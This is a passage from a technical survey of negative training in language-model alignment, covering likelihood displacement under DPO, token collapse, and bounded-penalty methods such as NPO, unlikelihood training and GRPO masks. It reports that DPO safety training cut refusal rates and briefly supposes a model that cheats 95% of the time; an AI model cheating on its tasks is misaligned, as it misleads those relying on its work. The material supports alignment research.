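This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the losses. So a developer may still be able to use closely matched pairs, such as Di and colleagues' convincing mistakes, as long as the model represents the two answers differently.

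### Safety training that reduced refusals

Likelihood displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and used another model to label each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both answers were of the same kind. They trained on these pairs with DPO.

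Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on requests held out of training. The training included no competing helpfulness goal that could explain them.

The problem came from the preference pairs. The models already refused so often that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. DPO then penalised one refusal in favour of the other, much as it had penalised "Never" in favour of "No", and probability moved to answers that complied. Razin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

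Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall in refusal rates and raised them instead. Keeping more than about 15% made refusal rates drop again. These results support the similarity explanation, but they also show that few of the pairs were safe to use.

The pairs came from the starting model, so they were on-policy only at the start of training. The experiment shows that collecting data from the model once isn't enough to prevent the problem, but it doesn't show what would happen if the trainer kept sampling new answers. A developer who wants to remove "goblin" could make the same mistake by ranking pairs in which both answers mention goblins.

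### How persistently preferred answers lose probability

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) followed individual answers over four epochs to check whether preferred answers that lose probability early in training later recover it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of summaries and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They compared DPO with their alternative, SquaredPO, which resists further drops in an answer's probability more strongly as it falls.

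The table covers only the preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch. It gives the share that kept losing probability in every later epoch up to the one shown.

| Fell in every epoch through | Llama, DPO | Llama, SquaredPO | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, SquaredPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% | 93.72% | 25.56% |
| Epoch 3 | 99.74% | 9.38% | 39.99% | 6.24% |
| Epoch 4 | 99.63% | 4.21% | 35.57% | 1.64% |

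When Llama was trained with DPO, nearly every preferred answer that lost probability at first kept losing it. SquaredPO mostly prevented this continued decline, although Llama's preferred answers still tended to lose some probability in the first epoch. The Qwen results suggest that the decline under DPO can be interrupted, since almost two thirds of the answers rose in probability again in at least one later epoch.

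Pipano and colleagues attribute the fall in probability to DPO's loss covering only the answers in the dataset. DPO is derived from an objective that keeps the model close to the reference model on every possible answer. But they show that a different objective, which keeps the model close only on the answers in the dataset, leads to exactly the same loss. In the best solutions to that second objective, every answer in the dataset ends up with at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet because the dataset has only two answers per prompt.

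*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data compares only the first two. If training lowers the probability of both, the probability of the third must rise, even though the data contains no information about its quality.

### Collapse onto tokens the model hardly ever used

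Under the squeezing effect, probability should move to outputs the model already favours. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (October 2026) reported a collapse towards an output the model had not favoured. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four answers about driving, using a loss that compares the answers' average log-probability per token. On new lists, the model put the best answer first 99.5% of the time, but when asked to write, it produced little except the token "textt", repeated.

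The original model gave the token "Textt" a very low probability. After 504 training steps, "Textt" had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens had lost. Fourteen of the 17 models tested collapsed in a similar way, 12 of them onto a single token. Two others mostly cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". The tokens that took over had typically started 17 to 39 units of log-probability below the model's most likely tokens, making them at least 24 million times less likely.

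The cause was that training had shifted the hidden state in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected answers. In the four collapsed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the shift lowered the average log-probability of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. Because the loss depends only on that gap, it did little to stop the shift from growing. The shift also raised some tokens' logits much more than others, and eventually one of them overtook the tokens the model usually ranked highest.

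Li and colleagues confirmed this by adding the shift to the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model, which then produced the same token on every new prompt. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits of a collapsed model reduced its broken outputs from 100% to 0%.

Ren and Sutherland's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that training changes only the layer that turns internal features into logits. In the *ECHO* experiments, the features changed too. Squeezing may still describe individual updates, but it doesn't predict where a long training run will end up.

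How far the loss kept pushing made a large difference, as the next table shows for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model. The second column gives the gap per token at which the push falls to about 1% of its strength at zero gap.

| Loss | Gap at which the push nearly stops | Training length | Repetitive or nearly empty outputs |
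| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-token ranking | 42 | usual | 99% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 2.4 | usual | 0.7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 2.4 | three times as long | 80% |
| DPO | 0.3 | usual | 3% |
| DPO | 0.3 | three times as long | 1% |

DPO spreads its target gap over the whole answer, so each token needs to contribute very little to it. This protected DPO from collapse more than its reference model did, since adding a reference model to the per-token ranking loss didn't prevent the collapse. The unbounded penalty at the start of this section has no stopping point.

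The SimPO runs show that a model can deteriorate without repeating itself. After the usual amount of training, its outputs were strings of unrelated words, and a reward model preferred the original model's answers about 90% of the time. SimPO did better when Li and colleagues started from a model already trained with SFT. The answers improved at first, and the model didn't collapse even with three times the training, though by then its answers were worse than before. Most of the runs started from models without SFT and used only one random seed, so the rate of 14 in 17 probably overstates the danger in an ordinary pipeline.

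### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

An answer's log-probability measures the chance of that exact wording, so it can fall while the model still gives the same answer in different words. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but the outputs that gained the most probability were "yes" and versions of the word with a space in front. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general training, since developers have successfully used DPO to improve instruction following.

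A few tokens can account for much of the fall in an answer's probability. Im and colleagues found that DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token in an answer typically fell by about 10. A fall of that size in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens' probabilities barely change. Im and colleagues think this explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred answers less likely.

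The gap between the two answers can therefore widen usefully while both lose probability. In Pipano and colleagues' results, this worked for a while and then failed. After one epoch of DPO, many preferred summaries were already much less likely, yet GPT-4 still preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time. That figure fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO stayed at about 51%, so it avoided this decline without clearly improving on the original model.

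A growing gap isn't good evidence that the fall is harmless. Across 17 of Li and colleagues' runs, the models that ranked new pairs most accurately tended to write the worst answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.78. Developers have to sample from the model to find out what replaced the penalised output.

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is more worrying when the model should learn to reproduce that answer, such as a worked solution from an expert or a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues contrast this case with pairs sampled from a model still in training, where the better answer may not be worth preserving. Few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability lost by a correct answer can easily go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

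## How methods keep penalties within limits

Researchers who defend penalties generally accept that an unlimited penalty damages the model. They argue that a penalty is useful if it weakens once it has worked and if training also preserves the rest of the model's behaviour. Some build these limits into the loss, while others keep the loss unchanged and restrict which answers the trainer may penalise.

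### Losses that ease off

A plain penalty on a bad token's log-probability pushes hardest when the token is already rare. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a loss that does the reverse. Instead of lowering the log-probability of writing the token, it raises the log-probability of not writing it:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p_c)$$

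Here $p_c$ is the probability of the bad token $c$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when that probability is zero. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_c} = \frac{1}{1 - p_c} \cdot p_c(1 - p_c) = p_c$$

When "goblin" has a probability of 1%, the unlikelihood loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the plain penalty. In the earlier four-token example, one step against "goblin" raises "bug" from 0.700 to 0.701, whereas the plain penalty would raise it to 0.803. An on-policy penalty has the same effect on average, so the unlikelihood loss gives stored examples much the same safeguard that fresh ones already have.

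Unlikelihood training also slows down as the unwanted token becomes rare, just as training on good examples does. If the only possible tokens are "error" and "goblin", the probability of not writing "goblin" is the probability of writing "error", so the unlikelihood loss on "goblin" equals the SFT loss on "error".

Welleck and colleagues used the loss to reduce repetition. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles, rewarding the correct next word at each position and penalising words that had already appeared. They then had the model continue passages and penalised the phrases it repeated. With beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 52.3% to 1.3%, compared with 0.6% in human text. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 25.6 to 26.7. Using only the second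 stage avoided this increase and still reduced the duplicates to 1.9%.

In the first stage, the trainer always had a correct word to reward where it penalised a wrong one, but a developer with only flagged answers has no correct words to reward. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi tried the unlikelihood loss without them, training normally on the unflagged tokens. The model began inserting a stray "??" into 1.1% of its summaries and 5.4% of its replies to comments.

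*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also bounds the loss. It keeps the log-probability for correct answers but uses the probability itself, which can't fall below zero, for wrong ones. For a single token with a reward of −1, the push is $p(1-p)$, which is weak for both rare and nearly certain tokens. The formula would do almost nothing if applied directly to a long answer, because the probability of a whole answer is tiny. It can have much effect only if the trainer applies it token by token or adjusts for length.

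For RIFT, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and gave correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones −0.2. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.7% with RIFT, 45.8% with rejection sampling and 40.7% with DPO. The rejection-sampling runs used a learning rate five times as high, so training on wrong answers may not account for all of RIFT's gain over rejection sampling. RIFT also needs less memory than DPO because it has no reference model.

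### Measuring the fall from a reference model

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) ties the strength of the penalty to how far an answer has already fallen. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it by deleting the chosen answer from the DPO loss and rescaling what remains:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

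Differentiating this gives the plain penalty's update multiplied by a weight:

$$w = 2\,\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The two models are identical at the start, so the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.013 when the log-ratio reaches −5, which means the answer is about 150 times less likely than it was at the start. The weight falls more slowly with a smaller $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.76 at the same log-ratio, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches the plain penalty.

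NPO keeps lowering an answer's probability, but more and more slowly. Suppose each step at full strength lowers the answer's log-probability by 1. After 1,000 steps, the plain penalty has lowered it by 1,000, while NPO with $\beta = 1$ has lowered it by about 7.6. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier, whose parameters drift in proportion to the number of steps under the plain penalty but to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

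The next table compares the push on a single bad token's logit. The RIFT column uses a reward of −1, and the NPO column uses $\beta = 1$ and a token that started at 90% probability.

| Current probability | Plain penalty | Unlikelihood | RIFT | NPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

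The NPO column would look very different if "goblin" had been rare from the start. At a starting probability of 1%, it would get a push of 0.99 on the first step, the same as under the plain penalty. NPO limits how long a penalty lasts, but it doesn't prevent squeezing in the early steps.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested NPO on unlearning, where the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They took a version of Llama-2-7B trained on questions about 200 invented authors, tried to make it forget some of them, and used a statistical test to compare its outputs with those of a model trained without those authors. When they tried to remove 1% of the authors, the plain penalty came closest to that model at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, even when combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors. At 5%, only versions of NPO reached a point where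 the test found no clear difference. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors did so while keeping most of the model's other abilities.

Training on examples about the remaining authors also improved the forgetting, up to a point. As the weight on these examples rose from 0 to 2, the model came closer to one that had never seen the data to be forgotten, but at 5 the match was worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the examples preserve sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts. If so, the examples limit the model's drift in a way that the reference model alone doesn't.

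The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with wrong facts. This counts as success in unlearning, since a model that had never read about those authors would also guess. A developer trying to stop false claims would have replaced them with other false claims. Xu and colleagues used the NPO loss in NOPO, where scaling by the share of passing answers addresses a related problem.

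### A gate on rejected answers

*Gradient-Gated DPO* adapts the penalty in preference pairs to the rejected answer's current probability. It multiplies that answer's term in the DPO loss by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. It never closes completely, but its minimum is only 0.007. Because the gate depends on the current probability, it protects against penalising an answer that was unlikely from the start, which NPO doesn't.

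On Pythia-410M, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.9 and of unrelated answers by 27.6. With the gate, the log-probability of chosen answers rose by 1.2 and that of unrelated answers fell by 1.4. Part of the improvement is indirect, because the gate stops a collapse in the rejected answer's probability from counting fully towards the gap between the two answers, so DPO's push on the chosen answer fades more slowly.

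The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by 8.5 instead of 14.5. The smaller increase may be worth accepting, since a model can have a wide gap and still write badly, but it is a drawback for a developer who mainly wants the rejected answer gone. Chosen answers can also be protected without gating. Cal-DPO, an existing variant that trains the implied reward towards a fixed value, raised them by 1.0.

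The threshold needs to suit the model and the data. One variant added rejected answers to the SFT stage and lowered the threshold to 0.03. On Pythia-410M, its gate hardly activated and chosen answers fell by 5.4. A second version of the gate uses the answer's least likely tokens instead of the average. At its default settings, this version can't reduce the penalty below about 44% of full strength, though it protected chosen answers slightly better.

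### Specifying where the probability should go

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi's method, targeted negative training, gives the model a full target distribution over the next token. The target is the distribution $q$ that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^o)$, where $p^o$ is the original model's distribution, among all distributions that give the unwanted tokens zero probability.

Let $Z$ be the total probability that the original model gives to acceptable tokens, and let $p^{\text{new}}$ be the distribution obtained by deleting the unwanted tokens and dividing the rest by $Z$. Then for every permitted $q$,

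$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^o) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^{\text{new}}) - \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the best choice of $q$ is $p^{\text{new}}$. In the four-token example, deleting "goblin" and dividing by 0.99 gives 0.707 for "bug", 0.202 for "error" and 0.091 for "fault". The probabilities of all the acceptable words rise by the same factor, so there is no squeezing.

To train towards this target, the developer takes answers from the original model and marks the unwanted tokens. The trainer then runs both the original and the new model over the same text and minimises

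$$L = \sum_{t \text{ flagged}} D\big(p^{\text{new}}_t, p_{\theta,t}\big) + \sum_{t \text{ not flagged}} D\big(p^{o}_t, p_{\theta,t}\big)$$

where $D$ is a KL divergence in one direction or the other. Wherever a token is acceptable, the target is simply the original model's distribution. The trainer can compute the whole target exactly and doesn't have to estimate it from samples.

When targeted negative training uses the same KL divergence as SFT, its first step at a flagged token is identical to an unlikelihood step. Both lower "goblin" in proportion to its probability and raise the other tokens in proportion to theirs. Later steps differ because the unlikelihood loss works from the model's current distribution, while targeted negative training keeps pulling the model back to a fixed one. On acceptable tokens, ordinary training raises the word the model sampled, which narrows the distribution,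 whereas targeted negative training preserves the alternatives.

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi tested this on a T5 model with 220 million parameters that wrote replies to online comments. A classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of the original model's replies. The table shows versions that cut that rate by at least three quarters. Similarity is a BLEU score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording matches the original model's replies.

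| Training | Toxic replies | Similarity | Stray "??" count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 4 |
| Plain penalty, normal training elsewhere | 1.8% | 13.6 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood, normal training elsewhere | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,122 |
| Target at flagged tokens, normal training elsewhere | 1.8% | 33.8 | 1 |
| Targets at all tokens | 1.0% | 60.2 | 3 |

The fourth row changes only the loss at flagged tokens, which was enough to eliminate nearly all the stray marks. But similarity improved only when the trainer also used targets for the acceptable tokens. The model therefore seems to have lost most of its original behaviour through ordinary training on its own sampled words, not through the penalty.

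The results were weaker for invented facts in news summaries. The versions with targets at every token couldn't cut invented facts by three quarters. A looser version did, but it stayed no closer to the original model than the unlikelihood loss. With a larger, billion-parameter model, the method did better than the older losses up to a reduction of about 50%. Beyond that, the older losses stayed closer to the original wording but produced more garbled text.

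The method requires labels for individual tokens and an extra copy of the model in memory. It can also make similar unwanted words more common. If the developer flags "goblin" but forgets "gremlin", the target gives "gremlin" a share of the probability that "goblin" loses. The target also keeps the original model's other faults. If a model cheats 95% of the time, gives an honest wrong answer 4.9% of the time and is right 0.1% of the time, removing the cheating leaves a model that is wrong 98% of the time.

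*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also trains towards a target distribution, but in RL. Its GRPO baseline used a KL penalty to keep the model near the version that had generated the answers. Without this penalty, the baseline's errors increased during training when rewards were sparse. These controlled experiments trained models from scratch, so they don't show that a model that can already write well needs a KL penalty.

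### Which answers a trainer may penalise

When RL makes several updates on the same batch of answers, GRPO limits the model's drift by clipping. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when sampled, and typically stops penalising the token once this ratio falls below 0.8.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a distribution has changed. GRPO can keep penalising a token that has dropped 19 percentage points, from 99% to 80%, because its ratio is 0.81, whereas a token that drops from 1% to 0.7% has a ratio of 0.7 and is already beyond the limit.

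To find which updates cause collapse, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so stable training should approach 100% accuracy. Without any clipping, training eventually collapsed even at a very low learning rate. They then blocked only the penalties on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. This stabilised training, although these penalties made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. Blocking penalties only after the probability had fallen by at least 0.8 did not stabilise it.

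A token can lose 0.5 in probability only if it started with at least that much, so these harmful penalties fell on likely tokens, whereas squeezing is worst when a penalty falls on an unlikely one. Qi and colleagues suggest that suppressing a likely token damages what the model has learned. The softmax may make this worse. A plain penalty barely affects a token at 99% probability, but its push grows from 0.01 to 0.5 as the probability falls to 50%. The mask stops this decline but does not protect a rare token such as "goblin".

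The comparison must also use the probabilities from the software that generated the answers. Training software can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, and the mask failed when Qi and colleagues used the training software's probabilities as the starting point. Their full method blocks both rewards and penalties once a token's probability has moved too far in absolute terms. In larger experiments, it learned faster than GRPO and remained stable where other methods sometimes collapsed.

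However, this kind of anchor moves, because each new batch comes from the latest model. The mask limits how fast the model changes, but a token can still lose some probability in every batch without ever triggering the mask. A fixed reference model can limit the total change.

### When the text before a token has become unlikely

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) reused old answers much more than standard GRPO does, making 1,024 updates on each batch instead of about four. Ordinary clipping kept training stable but blocked so many updates that accuracy stopped improving early. With looser clipping, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

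Before a collapse, some tokens in penalised answers had become thousands of times less likely than when the model sampled them. Blocking the updates on the tokens that followed them prevented the collapse. Blocking the updates on the unlikely tokens themselves didn't help, because GRPO multiplies each token's update by its probability ratio, and theirs was already tiny.

Suppose an old answer contains "goblin", and the model is now 10,000 times less likely to write that word. The next word may still have a ratio of 0.9, so GRPO penalises it at nearly full strength, even though the model would hardly ever reach that point. The ratio for the two words together is 0.00009. The trainer therefore makes large changes in contexts that the model now rarely produces, and these changes can spread to contexts that it still produces.

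Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, drops a penalised answer entirely once any of its tokens has fallen this far. It matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models, and generating answers in a few large batches shortened training by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The method makes stale penalties safer but doesn't set how strongly to penalise fresh answers, and they tested it only on mathematics.

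*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar rule used to train a large open model. The trainer leaves out an answer if it has a negative advantage and its probability has changed too much since sampling, but keeps answers with positive advantages. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. The company reports that the rule made training more stable in some situations, but gives no figures for the improvement.

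DeepSeek's rule averages the changes in the tokens' log-probabilities. As Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARM*, this lets opposite changes cancel. If one token becomes ten times as likely and another becomes a tenth as likely, the average change is zero. They average the absolute changes instead. With this mask, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 70.4% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 67.3% when opposite changes could cancel and 64.1% with no mask. This isn't a direct test of DeepSeek's rule, because both masks also dropped answers with positive advantages. Strict filtering can also discard a lot of data. On one batch of 1,024 answers, the absolute version would have rejected 863.

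### Balancing penalties against rewards

Even modest penalties can together outweigh the rewards. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPO* that tokens with negative advantages dominated training on answers from earlier versions of the model. Early in training, most answers are wrong, and the model writes longer answers to hard questions, so wrong answers contribute more tokens than correct ones.

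BAPO adjusts GRPO's clipping limits at every update until positive tokens make up a chosen share of the loss. It first raises the upper limit, which lets in more rewards for tokens that have become more likely. If that isn't enough, it raises the lower limit, which blocks more penalties on tokens that have already become less likely. Xi and colleagues report that BAPO worked better than GRPO at several levels of staleness and narrowed the model's range of answers less.

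Zhu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their best results came from giving rewards a tenth of their usual weight. Part of the difference may be due to staleness, and part to BAPO mainly blocking penalties on tokens that are already rare, where squeezing is worst. But the right balance for a given model is hard to determine, and developers using BAPO have to choose it themselves. BAPO also doesn't limit the damage to any particular answer.

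The table compares the methods. For the RL methods, the data must include the probability of each token at the time of sampling.

| Method | What it bounds | What anchors the model | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikelihood | Push on tokens that are already rare | Only the ordinary training alongside | Flagged tokens |
| RIFT | Push on wrong answers that are already unlikely | Only the correct answers alongside | Answers with scores |
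| NPO | Further push on answers that have fallen | Reference model, ideally with good examples | Unwanted answers |
| Gradient-gated DPO | Push on rejected answers that are already unlikely | Reference model and chosen answers | Pairs of answers |
| Targeted negative training | Change in the whole distribution at each token | Original model | The model's own answers with flagged tokens |
| Qi and colleagues' mask | Fall in a token's probability since sampling | Model that wrote the batch | RL answers with scores |
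| μ-GRPO | Penalties on answers that contain a nearly eliminated token | Model that wrote the batch | RL answers with scores |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's mask | Penalties on answers that have drifted | Model that wrote the batch | RL answers with scores |
| BAPO | Share of the loss that comes from penalties | Model that wrote the batch | RL answers with scores |

These limits reduce the harm when a detector wrongly flags a good answer, but they don't prevent it. With $\beta = 1$, NPO can make that answer about 150 times less likely before the penalty nearly stops. Targeted negative training sets the target probability of a wrongly flagged token to zero.
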